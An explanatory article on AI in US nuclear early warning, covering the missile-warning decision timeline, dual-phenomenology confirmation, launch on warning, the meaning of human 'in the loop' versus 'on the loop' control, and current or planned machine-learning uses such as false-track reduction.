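# AI in nuclear early warning: human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control

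## How a missile warning becomes a decision

Nuclear early warning is the detection of a missile launch or an incoming attack by satellites, radars and the centres whose staff interpret their data. The United States and the Soviet Union began building such systems early in the Cold War, when long-range missiles cut warning time to half an hour or less. Leaders who want to be able to respond before the warheads land still depend on these systems. Computers have sorted the sensor data almost from the start, and the US military now wants artificial intelligence (AI) to do more of that work. This raises the question of which steps should require a person's approval and which need only a person's supervision. Answering it requires knowing what the steps are and how long each takes.

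The United States is the best-documented case. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems support the president's control of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernising them to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034.

This equipment is called NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. It includes the warning sensors, the computers behind them, the command posts and the radio links to submarines and bombers. Nuclear command and control, without the third C, is the exercise of authority over the forces. In the United States that authority belongs to the president alone, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule a launch order, according to a separate Congressional Research Service brief. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the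 Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026), a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, granted that the distinction used to look pedantic. He argued that it matters now because advanced AI can affect the two in very different ways. A program that cannot launch weapons can still change the information a president acts on.

### From the rocket plume to the launch order

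*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of the American decision process for a missile fired from Russia. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear alert postures, reconstructed the timeline as an outsider. The exact minutes may therefore be inexact, but the sequence broadly agrees with official studies.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
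| --- | --- |
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the rocket's plume |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that an attack is under way |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
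| 17–17.5 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

Infrared satellites detect a launch first because rocket engines give off so much heat. The current American satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, watch from high orbits and send their data at once to several warning centres. The engines burn for only four to seven minutes, and after that the warhead coasts through space, cold and dark by comparison. Radar can follow it there, but ground radar cannot see past the curve of the Earth, so the stations in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cannot detect the missile until it climbs above their horizon. This happens nine minutes or more after the satellites first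 detect it.

A plume over Siberia is only a detection, because test missiles and satellite launchers also make plumes. The next step, attack assessment, is to judge whether the attack is real, how large it is, who launched it and where it is going. The warning teams work at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, and at Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. At minute four they have only satellite data, and they must rate their confidence as none, medium or high.

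That judgement draws on human analysts, who interpret the sensor data, estimate the scope of the attack and weigh both against the international situation, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019). The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, conducted the study at Congress's request and interviewed serving and retired officials for it. Considering the international situation is a strong safeguard when tensions are low, because a surprise attack would make little sense then. During a war with Russia, it would make a false warning seem more credible.

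If confidence is medium or high, conference calls begin. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) describes an escalating series of calls, beginning with one to assess the early data, followed by a missile attack conference as the indications grow stronger, and then a final one to send orders. Many conferences never involve the president because the participants conclude that the warning was false. According to Blair, senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events, and those who do join mostly listen unless the president asks for their views.

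The president then chooses a prepared option, or a custom one if there is time, and reads out codes to confirm their identity. Staff in the war room turn the choice into a message about half as long as a tweet, containing the launch time, the chosen option and the codes that unlock the weapons. Nobody can recall a land-based missile after it has left its silo.

Chambers and colleagues object to presenting the process this way, as a straight line from warning to launch, because it makes firing look like the default. They argue that officials would move back and forth between working out what is happening and working out what to do, and that a president can always decline to fire. This is fair for most nuclear crises, which might last hours or days. It is less reassuring for the case in the table, where they acknowledge that a president would have "a limited number of minutes".

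### How many minutes remain

Blair's timeline gives the president seven minutes to decide, from minute 10 to minute 17. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate of less than ten minutes, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risk, allows two or three at best. None of these numbers comes from a real attack. Analysts start with the half hour and subtract the time needed to confirm the attack and launch the missiles, so their results vary with how long they allow for those steps. Another Nuclear Threat Initiative calculation puts launch procedures at about two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine ones, which leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes, respectively, for warning and decision together.

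Evidence is still coming in during the president's seven minutes of deliberation. The radars make contact somewhere between minute 10 and minute 15. If they do so at minute 15, the president has only two minutes left with reports from both kinds of sensor, which is close to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's figure.

A missile from a submarine close to the American coast leaves less time. The Congressional Research Service puts its flight at about half that of a missile from Russian soil, or roughly 15 minutes, and Hays writes of "only minutes" of warning for submarine-launched weapons. Blair gives no separate timeline for this case, but his steps allow a rough estimate. Ten minutes pass before the president starts to deliberate, and another ten pass between the president's order and the last silo launch. These steps would take 20 minutes, longer than the missile's flight, even if the president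 spent no time deliberating.

Everyone would hurry and some steps would take less time, but the process can only be shortened so far. The National Security Archive (2019) published a declassified 1975 RAND estimate that Minuteman missiles, the American land-based type, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Subtracting that from 15 minutes leaves eight for detection, assessment, the conference and the choice combined. Such a missile might also be heading for Washington rather than for a silo. Chambers and colleagues call an attack on the national leadership the most worrisome threat in terms of decision time, since it could kill the person who has to decide. Strategists use the term "decapitation" for an attack that kills the leaders, or cuts the links, needed to order retaliation.

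Some weapons might give no warning. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight.

### Why the rule asks for two kinds of sensor

American officials look for confirmation from what the Pentagon calls "two independent information sources using different physical principles" before they treat a warning as a viable threat. This rule is called dual phenomenology, and in practice the two sources are infrared satellites and radar. The system that applies it, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, also uses sensors that detect nuclear detonations. Combining data from several sensors into one picture or estimate is called sensor fusion, and it is one of the tasks people most often propose for AI.

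The difference in physics matters because sensors of the same kind tend to make the same mistakes. Sunlight glinting off high cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared detector, and a second infrared detector with a similar view may make the same error. A radar will not, because it measures reflected radio waves. Radars can register false echoes of their own, which an infrared satellite does not detect.

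Suppose, for illustration, that the satellites produce a convincing false attack in one hour out of every 10,000, or about once in 14 months, and that the radars do the same. If their errors are independent, both will occur in the same hour once in 100 million hours, or about once in 11,000 years. Now suppose that a shared fault, such as a corrupted computer that handles both data streams, also produces a false attack on both systems in one hour out of every million. A false attack confirmed by both will then occur about once in 114 years. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared fault, so improving either sensor hardly reduces it.

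Requiring two sources protects against false alarms only to the extent that the sources are independent. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from a test scenario and a faulty chip in the computers downstream of the sensors, and Hays links the Pentagon's guidance on two independent sources to those incidents. Chambers and colleagues add a newer possibility, that a third party might hack the warning system and feed it false data. Any software that merges the two streams before a person sees them can make them less independent, whether or not it uses AI.

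The second sensor is also not always available. Hays points out that the United States has closed the southern-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves it more exposed to missiles from the south. An older problem is that the rule applies to the final assessment, but the alarm starts before then. Hays suggests that satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president, and that happens in Blair's timeline.

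### Launching on warning or waiting

This haste is needed only for launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors have detected an attack and before its warheads land. The alternative is to ride out the attack, establish what happened, and retaliate with the forces that survive. The ability to do that is called second-strike capability.

The vocabulary is inconsistent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative uses "launch under attack" for firing before Russian missiles reach their targets, whereas Hays uses it for firing only after the first warheads have detonated. Chambers and colleagues instead use "employ before destruction", which at least makes the motive clear.

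According to the National Security Archive, the first Ballistic Missile Early Warning System gave commanders about fifteen minutes' notice and a rudimentary ability to launch on warning. By 1968, an official history at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, included the view that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. The Carter and Reagan administrations wrote the option into the war plan.

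The pressure to launch before an attack lands comes from missiles in silos. According to Chambers and colleagues, a president would face this choice when part of the force is under threat, it can't be moved to safety, and there is time to fire it first. Bombers can take off and submarines on patrol are already hidden, but land-based missiles sit at fixed points that Russia has known for decades, so they meet all three conditions. If an attack threatened only a few dozen silos, hundreds of other missiles would remain, and there would be little cause to rush. Only a massive strike that looked likely to succeed would force the president to choose before impact, and they consider such a strike extremely unlikely.

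Submarines make waiting possible because an attacker cannot find them. Whatever happens to the silos, the submarines at sea can still fire an hour or a day later. In Blair's timeline, even when the president orders a prompt launch, the submarines begin firing at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that waiting allows more time to understand events and lowers the risk of retaliating against a false alarm. If the alarm is real, however, nuclear weapons go off on American soil before the United States retaliates.

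Critics of the option to launch silo-based missiles before an incoming attack lands point to the false alarms of the Cold War. They argue that a president who could not fire within 30 minutes would have to wait for better information. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option. They argue that an enemy has less reason to attack the silos if it knows the missiles may already be gone than if it can count on destroying them. They also judge the chance of a massive launch when there is no threat to be extremely low. But their deterrence argument is weaker if the submarines are as safe as the same study says, because the submarines already guarantee retaliation.

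The stronger reason for haste is that the chain of command might not survive an attack. Submarines can wait for an order only if someone survives to give it and a radio link survives to carry it. A president who doubted either might feel pressure to order a strike early, even if the submarines were safe. Sturdy communications therefore give a president more time to decide, and Chambers and colleagues count the survivability of the forces and of NC3 among their three most important improvements. They also report that the United States has improved its continuity-of-government plans, with an emphasis on keeping a decision-maker alive, to relieve some of this pressure.

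Successive US administrations have said that they do not rely on launching on warning, but they have kept the ability to do it. Hays says Washington deliberately does not publish how it would respond, so that an attacker cannot plan around it. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, group Russia with the United States because both run vast Cold War systems with hundreds of nodes. China's system, in their account, is simpler and newer, with no old hardware to retrofit. Like the United States, Russia pairs infrared satellites with ground radars. It also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending launch orders after a decapitating strike. China came late to missile warning and for decades planned to absorb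 an attack before retaliating.

### Always and never

The whole system must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never go off otherwise. Hays calls this the always/never rule. Engineers call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

The requirements of "always" and "never" conflict. Spare command posts, airborne relays and fast conference calls serve "always". Locks, codes and two-person rules serve "never" by slowing the process down. The electronic locks on most American warheads are there to add friction, as Hays puts it. In early warning, the conflict is over how much evidence analysts should require before they report an attack. If they accept slight evidence, they will rarely miss a real attack but will often raise false alarms. If they insist on strong evidence, false alarms become rare, but confirmation may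 come too late to be useful. Better sensors reduce this trade-off but don't eliminate it.

During the Cold War, the United States kept warning and response separate as a safeguard. NORAD assessed attacks, and Strategic Air Command would have carried out the response. Hays credits this arrangement with tempering the pressure for a quick launch. Blair reports that the separation has since weakened. Strategic Command, the successor to Strategic Air Command, has become more central to assessing signs of attack and notifying the president, while it also recommends the response.

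### Written rules and learned ones

Automation has been part of early warning for decades. In the early 1950s the United States began work on SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of large computers that combined data from many radars into one picture of the sky and helped operators steer interceptors towards Soviet bombers. Missile warning radars followed later in the decade. Today, computers process the satellite signals and, once radars detect the warheads, update the predictions of where they will fall. People rate their confidence in the warning, run the conferences and make the decisions.

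Most traditional software of this kind is rule-based, meaning that engineers write the conditions for an alert in advance. A simple rule might raise an alert if a heat source exceeds a certain brightness on three successive scans and moves like a climbing rocket. The program applies its rules the same way every time. When it goes wrong, an investigator can usually trace the error to a particular rule, a bad input or a broken part. Its weakness is that the rules cover only the situations the engineers foresaw.

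In machine learning, the technique behind most of what people now call AI, engineers gather examples instead of writing the rule themselves. The examples might be thousands of infrared recordings labelled "missile", "space launch" or "sunlit cloud". A training program adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the model's answers match the labels. Given a new recording, the finished model returns a score, perhaps 0.97 for "missile". Machine learning is attractive because the model can detect patterns too subtle or too numerous for anyone to write down. But engineers cannot point to a line of code as the reason for the 0.97, and the score deserves trust only to the extent that the new event resembles the examples.

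This difference affects how a military assures itself that a system is safe. Nuclear warning satellites are formally certified, a process Hays describes as a rigorous check that the system will perform exactly as intended, even under attack. Engineers can compare a written rule with its specification, but a learned model has no such rule, so they test its outputs on as many cases as they can collect or simulate. Hays asks how the military could keep the same assurance once learned models help merge sensor data or advise commanders, and he leaves the question open.

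## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean for nuclear warning

Militaries that want to use machine-learning models in their warning systems usually promise that a human will keep control. Officials and researchers describe the human's role as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". The easiest way to tell these apart is by what happens if the person does nothing.

With a human in the loop, a step goes ahead only if a person approves it. With a human on the loop, a step goes ahead automatically unless a supervising person stops it. If the person does nothing, the step happens only in the second case. For example, a bank transfer that waits for the customer's confirmation has the customer in the loop, while a direct debit, which leaves the account unless the customer cancels it, has the customer on the loop.

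A human is out of the loop when a step goes ahead and no person can approve or stop it in time. A supervisor who has a stop button but only half a second to press it is therefore out of the loop, regardless of the official label.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in battle, and it draws the line differently. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine defines human-in-the-loop systems as those "in which a human initiates actions", and contrasts them with future systems in which AI initiates actions and a human monitors. This definition is less useful for missile warning, where software nearly always starts the process. Suppose a program spots a plume, drafts an alert and waits for an officer to sign it. The program initiated the alert, but the alert can't leave the warning centre without the officer's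 signature, so the officer is in the loop if we judge by what happens by default.

### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets. The main American rulebook, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version and uses its own categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator," as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which act by themselves but let an operator override them.

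Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. The match is inexact because an operator who fires a homing missile at a chosen ship has used a semi-autonomous weapon but may be unable to control it after launch.

In its 2012 directive, the Department of Defense called supervised autonomous weapons "human-supervised". The new version dropped "human" from that term and, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, from before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. The change is smaller than it looks, since the directive defines an operator as a person.

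Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle, provided they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. The second exemption makes sense because if a ship's defences wait for approval and nobody gives it, the incoming missile hits the ship.

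Elsewhere the directive sets the opposite default. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request operator input before continuing. For most weapons this is the cautious choice, because a weapon that doesn't fire doesn't shoot anyone. Inaction is less safe in missile warning, because a real attack could go unreported.

The directive's rules on scope and policy do not mention nuclear weapons. They also exclude "systems that are not weapon systems", which on an ordinary reading covers an infrared satellite and the software that scores its data. The senior review would then apply to a new drone that chooses its own targets, but not to software used to help warn the president of incoming missiles. The American pledge to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear use comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Su, Wan and colleagues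 (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that this is a stricter standard than the one for conventional weapons, where the directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The directive may soon change. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June ordering a rewrite within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early October.

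The same machine can be used with a person in the loop or on the loop, depending on the procedure its operators follow. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, because it can carry out a whole mission while a person watches. In the field, however, an operator must approve each strike, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Warning software could be just as flexible. In September 2026, Military Times reported on a Pentagon request for alerts that can support in-the-loop, on-the-loop or automated work.

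### One chain, several loops

The most important decision for an armed drone is whether to strike, but nuclear warning involves a chain of decisions across several command posts, and each decision can have its own form of control.

| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting | An analyst confirms each heat source before the software starts tracking it | The software starts a track by itself, and an analyst can delete it | The software starts tracks faster than anyone can review them |
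| Filtering out false tracks | The software flags a track as false, and an analyst must agree before it disappears | The software discards the track unless an analyst restores it | The software discards the track and no analyst sees it |
| Rating confidence | The software proposes a rating, which counts only when an officer signs it | The rating enters the report unless an officer changes it in time | The rating enters the report at once |
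| Alerting leaders | An officer must start the conference call | The software starts the call after a countdown unless an officer cancels it | The software starts the call at once |
| Recommending options | An adviser approves each option before the president sees it | Options reach the president unless an adviser withdraws them | Options reach the president with no adviser able to review them |
| Ordering launch | Nothing launches unless the president orders it | The system issues the order after a countdown unless an authorised person cancels it | The system issues the order and nobody can cancel it in time |
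| Transmitting the order | An officer must release the message | The software chooses a route and sends the message unless an officer halts it | The software sends the message before anyone can intervene |

The American system already mixes these forms, since computers process the satellite signals and people make the later judgements.

With a human on the loop, the likely error depends on which step is automated. If the system sends alerts automatically, an inattentive supervisor lets false alarms through. When software filters tracks, the same inattention may let it discard the track of a real missile. This second error is harder to notice, because a false alert brings people to their consoles and telephones, while a wrongly discarded track leaves the screen quiet, as it is on almost every other day.

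A government can also keep a person in the loop for launch without requiring anyone to approve the alert that prompts the decision. Suppose the software rates a track "high confidence", the rating enters the report because nobody stops it before a countdown ends, and the conference call starts. Some minutes later the head of Strategic Command briefs the president. The president is in the loop because no missile launches unless he or she orders it, so officials could truthfully claim that a human decides on nuclear use. But the president would have less than ten minutes to consider a warning that nobody had approved.

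People later in the chain may not catch the mistake. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) warn that errors can spread undetected through a complex system whether or not humans remain in the decision loop. One reason is that each person tends to see the previous step's output rather than the evidence behind it. The adviser on the call hears "high confidence" but does not see the infrared picture. Saltini and Pan imagine software that invents threat data. Backup systems might correct the data automatically, or operators might catch the error by checking the original data from the early-warning system. Checking only the software's summary would not provide this second safeguard. If both safeguards fail, the false data becomes the basis for strike recommendations.

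### The same track in two warning centres

Two hypothetical warning centres have the same sensors and software. At minute 1, an infrared satellite picks up sunlight reflecting off high cloud. The software classifies the reflection as a missile launch and drafts a high-confidence alert, which is due at minute 4, as in Blair's timeline. In this example, a proper check compares the track with the view from a second satellite at a different angle, takes two minutes and always gives the right answer.

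In the first centre the operator is in the loop, and the alert goes out only if the operator approves it. In the second the operator is on the loop, and the alert goes out at minute 4 unless the operator cancels it.

An attentive operator starts the check at minute 1 and knows by minute 3 that the track is false. The in-the-loop operator then needs to do nothing, and the on-the-loop operator has one minute left to press "cancel", so neither centre raises a false alarm.

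If the operator is absent, the alert in the first centre stays in a queue and the false track goes no further. In the second centre, the alert goes out at minute 4, and officers begin connecting a conference call in response to a false track caused by sunlight.

Now suppose the operator reaches the console at minute 3:30, with 30 seconds left. The check cannot finish before minute 5:30. If the operator waits for it, the first centre sends no alert, while the second sends a false alert and retracts it 90 seconds later. If the operator guesses instead, a hasty approval causes a false alarm in the first centre, while a hasty cancellation prevents one in the second. But the screen already shows a high score for "missile", and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes the operator more likely to approve the alert in haste and less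 likely to cancel it.

If the satellite has detected a real missile, the in-the-loop operator must approve the alert by minute 4. If that operator is absent, the warning stays in the queue. An absent operator does no harm in the on-the-loop centre, because the alert goes out unless someone blocks it.

| Operator | False track, in the loop | False track, on the loop | Real attack, in the loop | Real attack, on the loop |
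| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive | No alert | Operator must cancel by minute 4; no alert | Operator must approve by minute 4; alert on time | Alert on time |
| Absent | No alert | False alert at minute 4 | No alert from this track | Alert on time |
| Has 30 seconds and waits for the check | No alert | False alert at minute 4, retracted at 5:30 | Alert at 5:30, 90 seconds late | Alert on time |

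If a warning stalled, the radars would still pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15. In Blair's timeline, the president starts deliberating six minutes after the first confidence report. If the alert went out only when the radars made contact and the later steps took as long as usual, the president would start deliberating between minutes 16 and 21. The order is due at about minute 17, so the president would have at best a minute to decide, and possibly no time at all. The United States could lose the option to launch its silo-based missiles before the attack landed, though its submarines could still retaliate later.

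A false alert does less harm at first, because people in later steps can still reject it. But it starts a hurried process based on a mistake, and correcting that mistake depends on every later check being better than the one that failed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software produces 40 convincing false tracks a year and the operator fails to act in time in one case out of 20. The on-the-loop centre would send about two false alerts a year because the operator didn't respond, while the in-the-loop centre would send none for that reason. In a real attack, the same lapse would give the in-the-loop centre a 5 per cent chance of stalling the warning, but it wouldn't delay the on-the-loop centre. False tracks are routine and a nuclear missile attack has never happened, so nearly every failure to respond will involve a false track. That favours requiring approval, unless a late warning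 would be so much worse than a false one that even a small chance of it matters more.

The answer probably also depends on geography. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that, during the May 2025 conflict with India, Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. An approval rule that takes 90 seconds of a half-hour missile flight to the United States would use up Pakistan's whole window.

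Designers could also have the software pass an unanswered alert to a second operator, or send it at minute 4 with a label stating that no person had reviewed it. The labeled alert would still arrive on time, and the label would help everyone who received it judge how far to trust it, although a frightened official might ignore the label.

### How officials use the words

Officials often don't say which step they mean. At a 2025 conference, a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers discussed AI in nuclear command and control. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) summarised their position as a requirement that humans be "in or at least on the loop". This wording accepts either arrangement, although the two produce opposite results when the operator is absent.

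The wording is the reporter's paraphrase. Two of the officers TWZ quotes directly said "in the loop" but meant different things by it. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara was talking about the launch decision, which he said the president would always make. Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at Air Force Global Strike Command, was worried about corrupted data and said the human should be there to make sure the data is "exactly right".

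Neuman also wanted AI to pick the fastest and most secure route for sending the president's order to the forces. He said a human operator would not be able to tell which routes an enemy had compromised. If so, an operator watching the software choose a route would have little basis for stopping it. People would then be nearly out of the loop on routing, even though the president would be in the loop for the order itself.

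There is similar confusion about Directive 3000.09. A Defense Department official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This seems to conflict with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention from its operator. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. Horowitz, who worked on the directive's update as a Pentagon official, was still correcting the same mistake after it came out, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

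These officials may mean that a human decides to switch the weapon on. When a commander activates a weapon for a single mission, that is at least a decision about a particular attack. But a warning system runs continuously for years, so by this standard the person who started the software would be in the loop for every alert it ever sent.

### More than a person's presence

In the first warning centre, the operator with 30 seconds is in the loop because nothing goes out without his or her approval, but the operator cannot tell whether the track is real. Diplomats and campaigners who found that kind of control inadequate have asked for "meaningful human control", a phrase now common in the international debate on autonomous weapons. Just Security calls it ambiguous, and governments have not agreed on a definition. The phrase is useful because it shifts attention from whether a person is present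 to what that person knows and can do.

The most concrete account in Su and colleagues comes from a 2024 United Nations report on what states consider necessary for autonomous weapons. People need enough information about what the system can do and the situation it is operating in. They must be able to exercise judgement and to limit the system's tasks, its targets, and where, for how long and on what scale it operates. They must also be able to change its mission, interrupt it or switch it off.

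These requirements apply fairly well to a warning centre. Enough information would mean the original infrared and radar data, along with the software's record of errors on similar tracks. To exercise judgement, an operator needs time to finish a check and the authority to reject a high score without proving it wrong. Limits might allow the software to draft alerts for some kinds of launch but not others. An operator who interrupts the software needs another way to assess the sensor data, because otherwise interrupting it would mean switching off the only warning system during a possible attack.

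By this measure, a person on the loop can have more control than a person in it. For example, a supervisor with three minutes, the raw data and a working cancel button has more control than an approver with 30 seconds and a score. The conditions for meaningful control affect how likely the person is to act well, while the default determines what happens if they fail to act.

Several nuclear-armed states dislike the stricter phrase. Su and colleagues report that Russia considers it inappropriate to speak of "meaningful" control or to discuss degrees of human involvement. Britain holds that the right amount of involvement varies with the weapon and the circumstances. The United States largely avoids the word "control" and prefers "judgment", and in 2016 it described its own standard as deliberately vague, for much the same reason Britain gives. This flexibility is reasonable for a category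 that includes both a ship's guns and a loitering drone, but it is harder to defend for nuclear warning, where the steps are few and the military knows them in advance.

The stricter standard also raises a problem unrelated to AI. In Blair's timeline, radar confirmation may reach the president with only two minutes left to decide. Even if AI were removed from the chain and people approved every step, the president might not have enough information or time to exercise judgement. Waiting until after the attack to decide would change that.

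## Where AI is used or planned in warning and command

Real warning software is hard to describe, partly because governments keep most of it secret and partly because "AI" can mean either written rules or machine learning. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 nuclear and AI specialists, the United States already uses "classic AI", meaning rule-based programs, at several points in its nuclear forces, and is probably exploring machine learning too. It is unclear whether it is considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Officials who disagree about whether AI already helps to warn of nuclear attack may therefore both be right, because they may be using different definitions of AI.

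The table below covers the United States and separates the two kinds of software. "Fielded" means the military uses the software in operations. "Under development" means someone is building, testing or buying it, and "proposed" means officials or researchers have only suggested it. "Unknown" means the public evidence doesn't establish its status.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out | Rule-based software | Machine learning |
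| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting and tracking launches | Infrared images and radar echoes | Tracks and alerts | Fielded | Under development |
| Removing false tracks | The speed, shape and altitude of each track | A label such as "probably not a missile" | Fielded | Under development, possibly in use |
| Finding faulty sensors | A sensor's readings over time | A warning that the sensor may be unreliable | Unknown | Proposed |
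| Fusing data | Tracks, images and intelligence reports | One picture, with confidence scores | Fielded | Under development |
| Predicting an attack before launch | Satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence | A forecast, or an alert about unusual activity | Unknown | Bought by the Air Force, but its role in nuclear warning is unknown |
| Supporting decisions | The threat assessment, the state of the forces and the war plans | Options and their likely consequences | Fielded | Proposed |
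| Protecting networks | Network traffic and equipment logs | Alerts, or automatic blocking and rerouting | Unknown | Under development |

None of the machine-learning uses has a plain "fielded" label. Classified programmes may be further along.

### Detecting and tracking launches

Automatic signal processing is the oldest form of automation in missile warning. The first warning radars used it to pick possible missiles out of cluttered echoes because, as Hays notes, the job was too difficult for people alone. By the 1970s, the infrared satellites of the Defense Support Program could automatically tell rocket plumes from the background.

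The software starts with hot spots in an infrared image or echoes in a radar beam. It measures features such as brightness and movement, compares them with the pattern expected of a missile, and links successive detections into a track, a running estimate of where the object is and where it is heading. According to Saltini and colleagues, the system automatically generates an alert when the measurements pass a preset threshold. They add that in the United States this happens only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's timeline, however, warning teams report their confidence at minute 4 with satellite data alone, so Saltini and colleagues may mean a later, more formal alert.

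*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a proposal to use machine learning to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. The satellites of the 1970s already did a crude version of this. A learned model might be able to use finer details of the plume, and it could report the likely type of missile as well as whether there was a launch.

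Tracking gets harder after the engines burn out, when a warhead may coast through space among decoys and debris. Hays reports that the Missile Defense Agency, which develops American interceptors and their sensors, has experimented with using AI to pick out missile trajectories amid clutter. Saltini and colleagues also point to the AN/TPY-2, a radar that uses algorithms to tell a warhead from the objects around it. Its manufacturer delivered the newest one in May 2025. The radar is in service, but its main job is missile defence, and it is unclear from public descriptions whether its algorithms were learned from data or written by programmers.

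### Removing false tracks

Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports about 1,200 false alarms for every real missile launch. SBIRS is the Space-Based Infrared System, the current American warning satellites. Very few of these false alarms come close to reaching a president. Nearly all are false tracks that the software starts by mistake and an analyst then has to dismiss. Satellites with more sensitive detectors make the problem worse because they also pick up more things that are not missiles.

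In January 2024 the defence news site C4ISRNET reported that the American defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. The training data are archived SBIRS tracks, both real and false. The program compares a new track's speed, shape and altitude with the profiles of known missiles and marks the track if it doesn't look like one. John Stengel, the Northrop director in charge, said the software would present the track to an operator, who would make the decision. He added that the company would have to add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared.

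Reim reports that the software cuts false tracks by 80 per cent, while Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated company web page, gives 70 per cent. These cuts would leave 240 or 360 false tracks for each real launch instead of 1,200. Neither percentage shows how many real missiles the software would mark as false, since discarding 80 per cent of all tracks at random would also remove 80 per cent of the false ones. Stengel said the design was meant to ensure that no real missile was sorted wrongly, but Northrop's web pages promoting the software do not give an error rate.

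It is also unclear what the operator would see. If the software presents every doubtful track for a decision, the operator still has to look at about 1,200 of them, though each comes with a recommendation. The big saving comes only if the software removes most of them from the screen or moves them to the bottom of a list, and then nobody approves each dismissal. Stengel described the operator as in the loop, but a cut of 70 or 80 per cent sounds more like software that filters by itself, with a person on the loop at best.

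Northrop expected to deliver the program in early 2025, and Reim reported that the satellites' ground stations would start using it that year. Neither the company nor the Space Force appears to have confirmed either. Northrop calls the software a "concept" on its web page, although the page may be older than the planned delivery. According to the page, a Space Force panel under Lieutenant General Michael Guetlein chose the project from more than 80 entries. Given this official backing, the software may well be in service by now, but the evidence only supports describing it as under development.

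### Finding faulty sensors

Some past false alarms were caused by faulty equipment rather than a misleading object in the sky, so a better missile classifier would not have prevented them. Agahi describes a proposal to have AI check sensor readings for unusual patterns that suggest a malfunction. The software would learn what a healthy sensor's output looks like, including its normal noise and usual number of detections. It would warn operators that a sensor might be unreliable when its readings departed from that pattern.

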